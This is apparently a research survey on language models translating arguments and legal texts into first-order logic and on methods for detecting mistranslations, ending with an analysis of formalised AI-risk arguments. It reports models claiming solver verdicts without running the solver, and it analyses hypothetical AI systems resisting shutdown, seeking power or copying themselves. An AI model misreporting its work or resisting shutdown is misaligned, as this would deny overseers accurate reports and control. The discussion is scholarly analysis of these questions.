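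A successful proof therefore shows that the added premises are sufficient, but not that they are true or that the author had them in mind. In mathematics, *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists "missing or extra assumptions" among the known ways a formal statement can pass Lean's checks, even with a complete proof, and still not mean what the original did.

### Axioms that models add to contracts

Wang and colleagues also had five language models translate contracts and statements into first-order logic for Z3. They prompted the models to write out assumptions about the legal context as explicit formulas. In one case, the contract requires each party to return materials on request, and the statement is that the recipient may keep some confidential information. The translation included axioms that were not in the contract text, about permissions, duties to return material, and obligations that survive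 the end of the contract.

The paper calls such invented axioms prevalent but doesn't count them. The closest measure is how often Z3 found a statement entailed when the contract left it open, which usually requires an added axiom or a mistranslation. The table gives percentages of all examples for three models. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B because their separate published error rates don't match the totals.

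| Model | Left open, but "entailed" in words | Left open, but "entailed" by Z3 | Entailed, but "neutral" by Z3 | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 |

All three models made unwarranted assumptions more often when they answered in words than when Z3 worked from their formulas. With Z3, the more common mistake was missing something the contract entails. So the models leave out or mistranslate needed axioms more often than they add unwarranted ones. The count of wrong answers excludes added axioms that didn't affect the answer or that led to the right one.

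The researchers also gave the formulas back to the models and asked them to classify each statement by running the solver. The models often output "entailed" or "contradicted" without running it, when Z3's answer for the same formulas was "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% without the unusable formulas). This is worse than an added axiom, because the missing premise never appears in the formulas, so a reader can't see it and reject it.

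A strict rule could keep out unstated axioms. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes instructions for checking translations, under which an axiom fails if no sentence of the source states it, "however true it is in the world". Unstated axioms that link synonyms or categories therefore fail too. The rule suits someone who wants to know exactly what a text states, but it would leave the question about the arctic fox unanswered and reject most of the valid arguments in the fallacy tests.

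### Premises nobody disputes and premises on which an argument turns

Authors leave some background premises unstated because they are obvious, such as that white surfaces reflect light or that a mother's sister is an aunt. They omit others because they take them for granted, even though critics don't, such as the premise that an AI system with goals will resist being shut down. A translator can safely add an obvious premise, but adding a disputed one tacitly assumes an answer to the question that the argument is about.

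A short proof by Cotnareanu and colleagues helps explain the difference. They show that the answer to a problem doesn't depend on which common-sense premises a system adds, as long as all of them come from a single stock that is consistent with the text. If one selection from the stock proved the claim and another refuted it, adding both to the text would produce a contradiction, so the stock would not be consistent with the text. The sides in a dispute don't share a single stock. Each side adds premises that the other rejects, and each can produce a valid proof of its own conclusion.

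Most of the experiments test obvious premises. ARGOS has to supply kinship rules, category links and everyday facts. NL2FOL needs rules such as "fields are outdoors", and its fallacy examples test only whether it avoids adding bad rules. The debate datasets are closer to real disputes, but the system chooses between two prewritten premises. In ARCT, the right choice is the premise that connects the reason to the claim, whether or not it is true.

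Background premises in legal texts can be disputed. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models formalise ten provisions of EU law. They then used a solver to find cases in which two formalisations of the same provision lead to different decisions, and turned some of these into short factual scenarios for a legal expert. Some of the disagreements matched real controversies in the legal commentary, with different models formalising different sides' readings without being asked to choose a side. Someone who used only one model would have received one side's reading with no sign that another existed.

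Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the choice of background premises to people. A solver would start from what the contract alone entails and find the smallest set of extra axioms that would change the answer from "neutral" to "entailed" or "contradicted". A lawyer would then decide whether to accept those axioms. They have not tested the idea, and it needs a restriction on which axioms the solver can propose. Otherwise the solver could always propose "if the contract says this, then the statement is true", which only restates the question.

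## How wrong translations can be detected

No program can compare a formula with what an author meant, because only the author knows that. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) makes this point and adds that a correct formula must allow everything the author meant to allow and exclude everything the author meant to exclude. Every automatic check therefore compares the formula with a substitute for the author's meaning, such as an expert's formula, a second translation or a language model's opinion. An undetected mistranslation can still lead to a valid proof, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls a "confidently wrong certificate".

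### Quizzing a formula

If a reference formula exists, a prover can test whether the translation is equivalent to it. This test gives only a yes or no answer, so a formula that omits one adjective fails just as a nonsensical one does. Suo and Emami (2026) developed a graded test called SIV (Structural Inference Verification). It uses the reference to derive statements that a correct translation must entail and statements that it must not entail.

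Their example is "Every car has a black, round wheel", with this reference formula:

∀x (Car(x) → ∃y (Wheel(y) ∧ HasWheel(x, y) ∧ Black(y) ∧ Round(y)))

SIV derives five statements that a correct translation must entail. Suppose a model's translation leaves out Black(y):

| Statement that must follow | Does it follow without "black"? |
|---|---|
| Every car has a black, round wheel. | No |
| If there is a car, there is a wheel. | Yes |
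| If there is a car, there is a black wheel. | No |
| If there is a car, there is a round wheel. | Yes |
| Every car has a wheel. | Yes |

For the second set, a program changes the reference in one of ten ways, such as by switching a quantifier or dropping a condition. Dropping Car(x) gives the claim that everything, not just every car, has a black, round wheel. The prover Vampire then checks the altered formulas, and SIV keeps only those that are stronger than the reference or contradict it.

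The score is 2T / (T + P + F), where P is the number of statements that must follow from the translation, T is how many of them do, and F is how many forbidden statements follow. The translation without "black" entails three of the five required statements and no forbidden ones, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The two required statements that don't follow also show what is missing. An omission lowers the score more when the sentence has fewer other details to get right. For example, leaving "black" out of "Every car has a black wheel" would score 0.67.

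Suo and Emami made 372 variants of formulas from FOLIO and sorted them into four levels to test whether the score reflects how bad an error is. They compared SIV with four older metrics. BLEU counts shared runs of symbols, BERTScore compares embeddings, Smatch++ compares formulas as graphs, and LE is the truth-table score from the MALLS paper. The table gives average scores.

| Variant | SIV | LE | Smatch++ | BERTScore | BLEU |
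|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Too strong | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Too weak, main structure intact | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Too weak, main structure broken | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Among the wrong formulas, the level of error accounts for 80% of the variation in SIV's scores, but at most 17% for any older metric. Smatch++, BERTScore and BLEU score the worst formulas higher than those one level above. Switching ∀ to ∃ changes only one symbol, while leaving out a detail deletes several. LE ignores quantifiers, so it did no better than chance at distinguishing formulas with a switched quantifier from correct ones, whereas SIV always distinguished them.

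Suo and Emami chose the levels themselves, and their choice doesn't suit someone who is checking an argument. A premise that is too strong can allow a proof of something the text doesn't support, while one that is too weak can only make a proof fail. SIV still gives the too-strong premise, the more dangerous error, a score of 0.93. Anyone using SIV to check arguments should therefore look at whether any forbidden statement follows, as well as at the total score.

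### SIV on real translations

Suo and Emami also had GPT-4.1 translate 150 FOLIO premises with and without a supplied vocabulary, and had the small model Qwen2.5-7B translate them without one. Of the 450 translations, 434 parsed. Another language model flagged possible errors. An expert then labelled 121 translations, including all the flagged ones, and confirmed 29 errors. The true number may be higher, because nobody rechecked most of the unflagged translations.

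Only 185 translations used a vocabulary close enough to the reference for a fair comparison of the metrics, and only 10 of those were wrong. SIV ranked a correct translation above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 81% for Smatch++ and 80% for LE. These differences could easily be due to chance. SIV separated the worst errors more clearly, giving them an average score of 0.20 and correct translations 0.80, while BERTScore's averages were 0.82 and 0.89.

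Strict equivalence rejected many correct translations, since only 58% of those labelled correct were equivalent to the reference. The audit found that the references for 16 of the 150 premises were wrong. Neither strict equivalence nor SIV can detect a wrong reference.

Without a supplied vocabulary, 71% to 78% of translations used predicates that differed from the reference. SIV matches similar names where it can and otherwise flags the translation as unscorable. SIV also gave a perfect score of 1.0 to one wrong formula, in which the model had written "if and only if" for "if", because none of the ten alterations tests for that error. Adding an eleventh alteration lowers the score to 0.89.

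### Comparing graphs or known answers

*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) turns the translation and a reference translation into graphs and scores their overlap without using a prover. The abstract mentions a strong correlation with expert judgments, but the paper gives no figure for it. The score meant to detect swapped arguments, as defined in the paper, treats Parent(alice, bob) and Parent(bob, alice) as a perfect match because they contain the same two names.

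Researchers can also check translations against a known answer instead of a reference formula. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) used texts whose conclusions people had already labelled as following from the premises. Their entailment-preserving rate is the share of these texts for which a prover can derive the translated conclusion from the translated premises, excluding proofs that work only because those premises contradict each other.

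GPT-4o scored between 1.1% and 2.9% on three datasets. When the researchers sampled 16 translations of each sentence and counted a success if any combination gave a proof, its score rose to between 8% and 13%. Some failures therefore came from translations that didn't fit together, often because the model used different names for the same concept across sentences.

Many of the remaining failures may not be translation errors. People had labelled a conclusion as following from the premises if a reader would think it most likely true. This standard is looser than logical entailment, so a faithful translation may lack a background premise needed for the proof. Some bad translations also raise the rate, because a translator that gives distinct concepts the same predicate will make more conclusions provable. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to raise the rate, and on one dataset its 16-sample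 score rose from 15% to 33% while it used fewer different predicates. The rate can't show whether the merged concepts were the same.

### The round-trip check

Someone checking a new argument usually has neither a reference formula nor an agreed answer. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a check that needs only the text:

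1. A model translates the sentence into a formula.
2. The model describes the formula in words, without seeing the original sentence.
3. The model translates that description into a second formula.
4. The solver Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The researchers applied the method to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each code had a fixed vocabulary, which they drafted by hand, extended with a language model and then edited. When the formulas differed, a model identified the first step that had gone wrong and redid that step and the ones after it, up to three times.

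A small entailment classifier compared each original rule with its description from step 2 to check whether the meaning had changed. A pair counted as drift in meaning, which is different from symbol drift, if the classifier labeled it contradictory or unrelated. All figures are percentages, and the drift figures are from after repair.

| Rules | Translator | Diagnosis by | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drift, rules that passed | Drift, rules that failed |
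|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7 | 85.3 | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3 | 82.7 | 13.7 | 34.6 |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3 | 90.7 | 12.5 | 35.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3 | 85.7 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1 | 78.9 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1 | 94.7 | 19.4 | 75.0 |

When one model did all the work, rules that failed drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. The groups of failed rules are small. For Claude on traffic rules, 3 of the 22 failed rules drifted, and the 75% in the last row is 3 out of 4. But failed rules drifted more in every row, and also before any repair, when the groups were larger (24% against 15% overall).

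The check raises many false alarms. One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, judged whether 25 of Claude's formulas were faithful, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and 1 had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a detail wrong. In those 8 cases, the mistake was presumably in the description or the second formula.

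Most of the repairs were also to these later steps. Claude traced the error to the first translation in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules. Fixing a later step makes the two formulas agree without changing the first formula, which is the one people would use. The rise from 45% to 85% is therefore probably due more to fewer false alarms than to better formulas.

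GPT-5.2's diagnoses were unreliable. It located the fault in the first translation 83% of the time for traffic rules and 97% of the time for wildlife rules. The prompt instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers repeated the first diagnoses of the same formulas without that instruction, the share fell from 84% to 9% for traffic rules and from 96% to 16% for wildlife rules.

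### Why two formulas can agree and both be wrong

The round trip uses the original sentence only in its first step. If the second and third steps are perfect, the two formulas will agree whether or not the first one is right. Take the invented rule "No vehicle may exceed 30 miles per hour unless it is an ambulance":

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct formula | ∀x ((Vehicle(x) ∧ ¬Ambulance(x)) → ¬MayExceed30(x)) |
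| Model's first formula | ∀x (Vehicle(x) → ¬MayExceed30(x)) |
| Description | No vehicle may exceed 30 miles per hour. |
| Second formula | ∀x (Vehicle(x) → ¬MayExceed30(x)) |

The first translation leaves out the ambulances. The description of that formula is accurate, and the second formula translates the description well, so the rule passes the check. Better models could even make the check less useful, because they would describe a wrong formula more accurately.

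The check still has some value, probably because a sentence that is hard to translate the first time is also hard the second time. Amrollahi and colleagues examined 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix. The causes of failure included missing predicates, nested "and" and "or", exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on something else.

A person who can't read logic could notice the missing ambulances by comparing the description with the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues used this comparison only to measure drift. Their classifier found drift in about 16% of the rules that had passed the equivalence test, which suggests that it could catch errors the test misses, though it also makes mistakes.

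*∀uto∃val* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by starting from a program-generated formula, which the model translates into natural language and back. The original formula is correct by definition, so if a different one comes back, the model has made a mistake. This method grades translators without human labels, but it can't check a sentence that someone has already written.

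### Independent translations

If several attempts to translate a sentence produce equivalent formulas, that is some evidence that they are right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes a stricter filter that samples many formulas and discards those that fail a mechanical test designed to approximate equivalence with the sentence. It notes that if the sentence is ambiguous, several faithful formulas with different meanings can remain. Attempts may therefore disagree because the sentence is ambiguous rather than because a translation is wrong.

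Agreement between repeated attempts is weak evidence that a translation is correct when the attempts are prone to the same mistake. If one model translates "a turtle has a shell" as a claim about a single turtle every time, all ten formulas will agree and be wrong. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Clark and Katz make the check more independent by not using a language model for it. Their program, FOL-Proof, parses the sentence with a large hand-written grammar of English and works out the readings the grammar allows. For "Every student saw a teacher", it derives one formula for each order of the quantifiers. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to either. FOL-Proof rejects a formula only if it has searched every reading and none matches. If it can't complete the search or the sentence contains a construction it doesn't support,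 it gives no verdict.

When the program gave a verdict, it was almost always right, and it clearly outperformed model judges and round-trip checks. The tests used three datasets of simple sentences, including ProofWriter and ProntoQA, and a new set of deliberately difficult cases. On ordinary prose, the program would probably have to abstain more often. It also accepts any reading the grammar allows, even one the context rules out.

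Clark and Katz also sent rejected formulas back to the model for repair. The repair rate was 4.8% without their program and 22.8% with its feedback. It reached 62.6% when the model was shown the closest formula from the grammar, but much of the translation then came from the grammar.

### Looking for contradictions

If a text is consistent but its formulas contradict each other, at least one formula is wrong. A solver can check for contradictions with little computation, and several of the pipelines described earlier do so. Weakening a premise never creates a contradiction, however, so the check can't detect that a translation has dropped a detail. It also can't detect symbol drift, which can only prevent proofs. It can detect a premise that is too strong, such as "all birds fly" in a text about penguins, or two concepts that wrongly share a predicate, but it doesn't show which premise is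 wrong.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a sentence and a formula directly, and unlike a prover it can take the meaning of the words into account. But it may accept far too many wrong translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a check of translated mathematics in which one model put each formal statement back into words and a second model compared the result with the original. When the researchers examined the translations by hand, they found that 67% were correct, far fewer than the second model had accepted.

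Kim and colleagues had a model judge the formulas behind 124 proofs that had led to wrong answers, and it rated the formulas as faithful in 95 cases (77%). Some of these ratings were probably correct, because the datasets themselves contain wrong answers and faulty problems. But the judge in this study also overlooked the Tokyo substitution, so the true share may be lower.

### Telling reviewers where to look

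A model that makes mistakes when judging translations can still help people decide which ones to check first. In their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues gave a model each sentence with its vocabulary and formula. The model labeled each formula "yes" (correct), "no" (wrong), or "?" (uncertain, or the sentence was ambiguous). It also generated a replacement for each formula labeled "no" or "?".

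Averaged over three models and three datasets, the resulting formulas were right 93% of the time after a "yes", 51% after a "no" and 28% after a "?". A reviewer should therefore check the items marked "?" before those marked "no", and leave those marked "yes" until last. Answers that a program can't parse come before all of these. The table shows what share of a dataset a person would have to review before 90% of its formulas were right, with Gemma 4 as the judge.

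| Method | FOLIO (%) | MALLS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, in random order | 76 | 76 |
| Gemma 4's own translations, in random order | 61 | 29 |
| Original formulas after Gemma 4's verdicts and replacements, most doubtful first | about 20 | about 5 |

Better ordering accounts for only part of the difference between 76% and 20%, because Gemma 4 also replaced many bad formulas before anyone reviewed them. The amount left to review also depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using its best-performing prompts, a reviewer would have to check 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS.

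These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrects every mistake they see. Real reviewers are less reliable, as the auditors' initial disagreements show. The models also introduced some errors. Their replacements lowered accuracy by up to 5% on the homework sentences, whose formulas were already correct.

Brunello and colleagues tried making the model a more suspicious judge by telling it to answer "?" whenever it had doubts, or to assume that a formula was wrong until it had searched for flaws and found none. Both prompts gave significantly worse results than neutral ones. With the better prompts, Gemma 4 answered "yes" to about half the items, and more than 97% of those answers were correct. A reviewer who skipped these items would have about half as many to check but would miss the few wrong translations that the model had accepted.

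### Which errors each check can catch

Nobody seems to have tested all these checks on the same set of errors, so the ranking below is based on how they work, with the most broadly useful first.

| Check | Symbol drift | Wrong quantifier | Added premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or model compares all the formulas with the whole text | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Several independent translations | If they differ | If they differ | If they differ |
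| SIV, with a reference formula | Flags some unfamiliar symbols | Yes | Only inside a sentence's formula |
| FOL-Proof's grammar | No | Yes, unless it abstains | Only inside a sentence's formula |
| Known answers | If it breaks a proof | If it breaks a proof | No |
| Test for contradictions | No | If it causes a contradiction | If it causes a contradiction |
| Round trip | No | Only by luck | Only by luck |

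Symbol drift is hard to detect one sentence at a time. "Maria is a pupil" becomes Pupil(maria), which is a good translation of that sentence. It passes the round trip, and FOL-Proof would accept it. SIV may hide the problem, because it renames predicates to match the reference before scoring, so Pupil could become Student. A simple program can help by listing every predicate that occurs in only one formula. Such a predicate can't link two premises, so it is either irrelevant to the proof or a possible case of drift.

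A wrong quantifier is the easiest of the three errors to detect if the check has an independent source for the correct quantifier. SIV gets it from the reference, and FOL-Proof gets it from the grammar. The round trip has no such source. If a model turns "A turtle has a shell" into a formula about one turtle, the description will be "Some turtle has a shell", and the second formula will repeat the mistake.

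An added premise is hard to detect because, if it has its own formula, there is no sentence or reference to compare it with, and it may be both true and consistent with everything else. Checking results against known answers can reward the error, since an added premise can allow a proof that would otherwise fail and so raise the score. The most direct safeguard is to require the translator to cite a source sentence for every formula. A program can then list the formulas that have no citation, but a person or a model still has to check that the cited sentences support the other formulas.

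## What the error rates imply for AI risk arguments

No published study appears to measure how accurately language models translate arguments about AI risk into first-order logic. People have written such arguments as numbered premises, theorems and probability diagrams, mostly by hand. Any estimate of the models' accuracy on these arguments has to start from error rates on other texts and adjust for the differences.

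### Numbered premises

In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the argument that advanced AI will end in disaster, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, offered numbered steps but conceded that not all of them were deductively valid. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, warned that people who expect ruin have raised their estimate of the odds after weighing many kinds of evidence, and that their real reason "isn't a crisp deductive argument".

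Joe Carlsmith wrote a leading numbered version of the argument for AI risk. Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* as six claims about the world by 2070, shortened here. A "misaligned" system is, roughly, one whose goals or behaviour people don't want.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to do so.
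3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans, with a high impact.
5. This problem will scale to humanity's full disempowerment.
6. Such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

This is far tidier than most prose, but a translator still has choices to make. If the translator treats each claim as a plain statement, claims 5 and 6 are enough to prove that a catastrophe will occur. A program that removed unused premises would then delete the other four, including the claim about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. In Carlsmith's own version, each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so a proof needs all six. Thorstad mentions this change in a footnote. Four of the six claims also refer back to earlier ones with "do so", "such" or "this problem", and indirect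 references like these caused the largest loss of accuracy in Li and colleagues' first rewording test.

Critics of AI risk arguments number their premises too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out an argument that fits into four short formulas:

| Premise, reworded | Formula |
|---|---|
| AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part. | H |
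| If so, reducing human frailty can reduce the risk. | H → M |
| There are other good reasons to reduce human frailty. | R |
| If both hold, there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios such as an AI takeover. | (M ∧ R) → L |

The conclusion L follows in two steps. Each letter stands for a whole sentence, so the argument needs no quantifiers and a model would be very unlikely to mistranslate it. But a prover would reveal no logical gap, because the argument already contains the conditionals that make it valid. A critic would have to dispute a premise, most likely the last one, which the paper calls open to debate.

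Other researchers have turned parts of the case into mathematics. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to define three strengths of the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines which formal models could be informative about such an argument.

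### A map with probabilities

The closest thing to automatic translation of AI risk arguments is *AMTAIR*, a prototype in which a language model reads a text and maps which claims influence which. In a second stage, the model attaches probabilities to the claims and links. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 claims and 29 links from Carlsmith's report.

An arrow in the network from "incentives to build" to "deployment" means that the incentives affect deployment, rather than being a formula that says they imply it. We can therefore use the network to calculate how likely a catastrophe is, but not to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

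AMTAIR has no measured extraction accuracy. Its documentation describes 70–80% structural accuracy as a level at which the system could be useful, and comprehensive validation as future work. Two people experienced in formal logic each spent four to six hours mapping another paper on AI risk by hand. They agreed almost perfectly on the main structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. According to the documentation, its maps also agreed well with human ones, but no figure is given.

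In one of its own illustrations, the passage says that power-seeking AI poses existential risks "without solved alignment", but the extracted chain omits that condition. The chain runs from AI development to an intelligence explosion, then to power-seeking, then to existential risk. In first-order logic, the omission would make the premise too strong.

### Theorems with defined terms

Researchers have had more success with theorems about AI safety. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean version of a theorem about debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. When a reader asked whether the "3/5" in the theorem was a mark out of five, Irving replied that it was a probability of success and only had to be above one half. One reply was enough because complexity theory already defines the theorem's terms, but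 it would not be enough to settle the meaning of "dangerous" or "misaligned".

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves a classic theorem about rational preferences in Lean and adds a formal definition of when an AI's preferences are aligned with human ones. Lean can check what follows from the definition, but not whether the definition matches what people mean by alignment or whether a real system satisfies it.

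For AI risk arguments, stating the claims correctly in formal logic is now a bigger obstacle than finding proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says, they can check its Lean statement in a few minutes and let Lean check the proof.

### The shutdown argument

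Here is a short argument of the kind that appears in essays on AI risk, with a translation.

| English | First-order logic |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI agents pursue goals. | ∀x (AdvancedAI(x) → PursuesGoals(x)) |
| Anything that wants to achieve something has reason to avoid being switched off. | ∀x (PursuesGoals(x) → HasReasonToAvoidShutdown(x)) |
| Systems that resist shutdown are dangerous. | ∀x (ResistsShutdown(x) → Dangerous(x)) |
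| So advanced AI is dangerous. | ∀x (AdvancedAI(x) → Dangerous(x)) |

To test the conclusion, a prover assumes that some advanced AI is not dangerous. It derives that this AI pursues goals and has reason to avoid shutdown. From the third premise, it derives that the AI doesn't resist shutdown. The prover finds no contradiction, because the formulas allow an AI to have reason to avoid shutdown and still not resist it, so it can't prove the conclusion. It can't refute the conclusion either, so the answer is "unknown".

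The proof succeeds if someone adds the missing step:

∀x (HasReasonToAvoidShutdown(x) → ResistsShutdown(x))

Thorstad disputes a more general form of this step. He separates the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents will pursue power. People making the argument often state only the first claim and treat the second as a consequence. As a counterexample, he says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law, which give him better reasons not to.

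He adds that even pursuing power isn't enough for a catastrophe, since most people pursue some money but very few pursue world domination. The third premise of the shutdown argument has the same weakness. An AI that politely objects to being switched off resists shutdown in some sense, but it isn't dangerous in the way that one copying itself to other computers would be.

Someone who defends the argument could reply that the missing step holds under certain conditions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that the usefulness of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. The added premise would then be weaker:

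∀x ((HasReasonToAvoidShutdown(x) ∧ CouldGainNearTotalPower(x)) → ResistsShutdown(x))

But the argument would now also need a premise that advanced AI could gain such power. The formulas are useful here because they show exactly what a defender has to add after each concession.

### How a merged predicate hides the gap

The translation above treats "pursue goals" and "wants to achieve something" as the same predicate. Without that, the proof would stop even earlier, at a step that few people would dispute. But if the translator also gives "has reason to avoid being switched off" and "resist shutdown" a single predicate, such as AvoidsShutdown, the second and third premises become:

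- ∀x (PursuesGoals(x) → AvoidsShutdown(x))
- ∀x (AvoidsShutdown(x) → Dangerous(x))

The prover now returns "true" because the formulas no longer require the disputed step. A reader looking for a premise to reject will find only these formulas and may conclude that critics must deny that AI systems have goals.

So the translator has to merge one pair of phrases and keep the other apart, although both pairs look like ordinary rewording. There are four possible results:

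| Phrases that share a predicate | Answer | First step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | From pursuing goals to wanting something |
| Only the goal phrases | Unknown | From having reason to avoid shutdown to resisting it |
| Only the shutdown phrases | Unknown | From pursuing goals to wanting something |
| Both pairs | True | None |

Merging only the shutdown phrases is also misleading. The proof then fails only because it lacks a harmless premise, the obvious link between pursuing goals and wanting something. A reader who adds this premise will get a proof and may think the argument had no other gap. Instructions to avoid symbol drift (using different predicates for the same concept) encourage merging, so they could make this mistake more common.

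A published system has made a similar merge. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, walk through an argument that society allows contraception and should therefore allow abortion. In the system's first attempt, one predicate meant "we allow/should allow x", which removed the step from what people do to what they ought to do. The proof passed the solver's check, which couldn't have caught the mistake because the merged formulas were valid. A language model used as a judge then flagged that the conclusion should be about what we should allow, and the second attempt used separate predicates.

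The formulas for the shutdown argument also make a smaller merge, treating the advanced AI agents in the first sentence and the advanced AI in the conclusion as the same thing. If some advanced systems aren't agents, the argument doesn't apply to them, even with the missing step added.

### If "AI agents" means "some AI agents"

Neither "Advanced AI agents pursue goals" nor "Advanced AI is dangerous" has a stated quantifier. If the first sentence means that some advanced AI agents pursue goals, its formula is:

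∃x (AdvancedAI(x) ∧ PursuesGoals(x))

With the missing step added, the premises prove that at least one advanced AI is dangerous, but not that all are. The table gives the result for each combination with the missing step included.

| First sentence | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | Yes |
| Some | Some | Yes |
| Some | All | No |
| All | Some | Only if at least one advanced AI exists |

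The argument's author may need only the weaker conclusion, since one dangerous system could be enough to cause a disaster. Carlsmith states explicitly, in his fourth claim, that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. But the two conclusions support different policies. If all advanced AI is dangerous, the obvious response is not to build it, whereas if only some of it is, people could try to identify the dangerous systems. A translator who chose "all" without saying so would attribute the stronger conclusion to the author.

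### The chance of getting ten sentences right

If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n sentences right with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for a short argument like the one about shutdown, a ten-sentence argument, and 29 sentences, one for each link in AMTAIR's map of Carlsmith's report.

| Accuracy per sentence (%) | 4 sentences (%) | 10 sentences (%) | 29 sentences (%) |
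|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2 | 30 | 5 | under 0.1 |
| 82.7 | 47 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 94 | 78 | 54 | 17 |
| 99 | 96 | 90 | 75 |

The first two rows use Gemma 4's scores on the corrected FOLIO, with and without ambiguous items. The 94% figure is o3-mini's score on homework about blocks. To have a 90% chance of translating all of ten sentences correctly, a model needs about 99% accuracy on each.

The FOLIO rows understate the chance of getting ten sentences right, because some of the scored items are whole stories. Gemma 4's accuracy per sentence was probably about 86% on all items and 90% on the clear ones. At those rates, the chance of getting ten sentences right would be about 22% for all items and 35% for the clear ones, instead of 5% and 15%.

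Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that mistranslates one sentence in a text will often mistranslate others, because the same author wrote them in the same style. Suppose half of all arguments are easy, with 99% accuracy per sentence, and half are hard, with 89%. The average is still 94%, but the chance of getting all ten sentences of an argument right rises from 54% to 61%. With an average of 94%, this chance must be between 40% and 94%, whatever the pattern of errors. It would be 40% if no argument contained more than one error, and 94% if the errors all fell in the same 6% of arguments.

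The true figure could also be higher for other reasons. The strongest models of late 2026 probably translate better than the ones that produced these scores. Scoring by strict equivalence also counts harmless differences as errors. And the prover's answer can be right even if some formulas are wrong, particularly if the proof uses only four of the ten sentences.

But all these scores come from tests in which the researchers supplied the vocabulary, and even the four-sentence shutdown argument has two pairs of phrases where the choice of predicate determines the outcome.

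Checking and correcting the translation of a long argument also takes less work than these percentages suggest. At 94% accuracy, ten formulas contain 0.6 errors on average, and at 74.2% they contain 2.6. A person can check ten formulas against their sentences in minutes. The low odds of a perfect translation therefore matter most to someone who wants to process thousands of texts without reading them.

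### The closest measurement

Ryu and colleagues' system comes closest to what someone would need for AI risk arguments. They ran it on 3,175 arguments, averaging 269 words each. Language models wrote more than half of them, and the rest came from debating handbooks, a *New York Times* debate column and other debate sources. A model first rewrites each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates the list into first-order logic. The lists have an average of eight premises, about 41% of them unstated in the original arguments.

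An expert checked 209 of these translations and judged all but two correct, an accuracy of 99.0%. At that rate, ten sentences would all be translated correctly 90% of the time. With so few errors in the sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 96.6% to 99.9%, which would put the chance of getting all ten right between about 71% and 99%.

This is much better than the scores on FOLIO, even though the model had to choose its own predicates. But it was translating sentences it had just written for that purpose. In the rewriting, it had already resolved the pronouns, cut the rhetoric and filled in the missing premises, so it made the riskiest decisions before the step that the expert checked.

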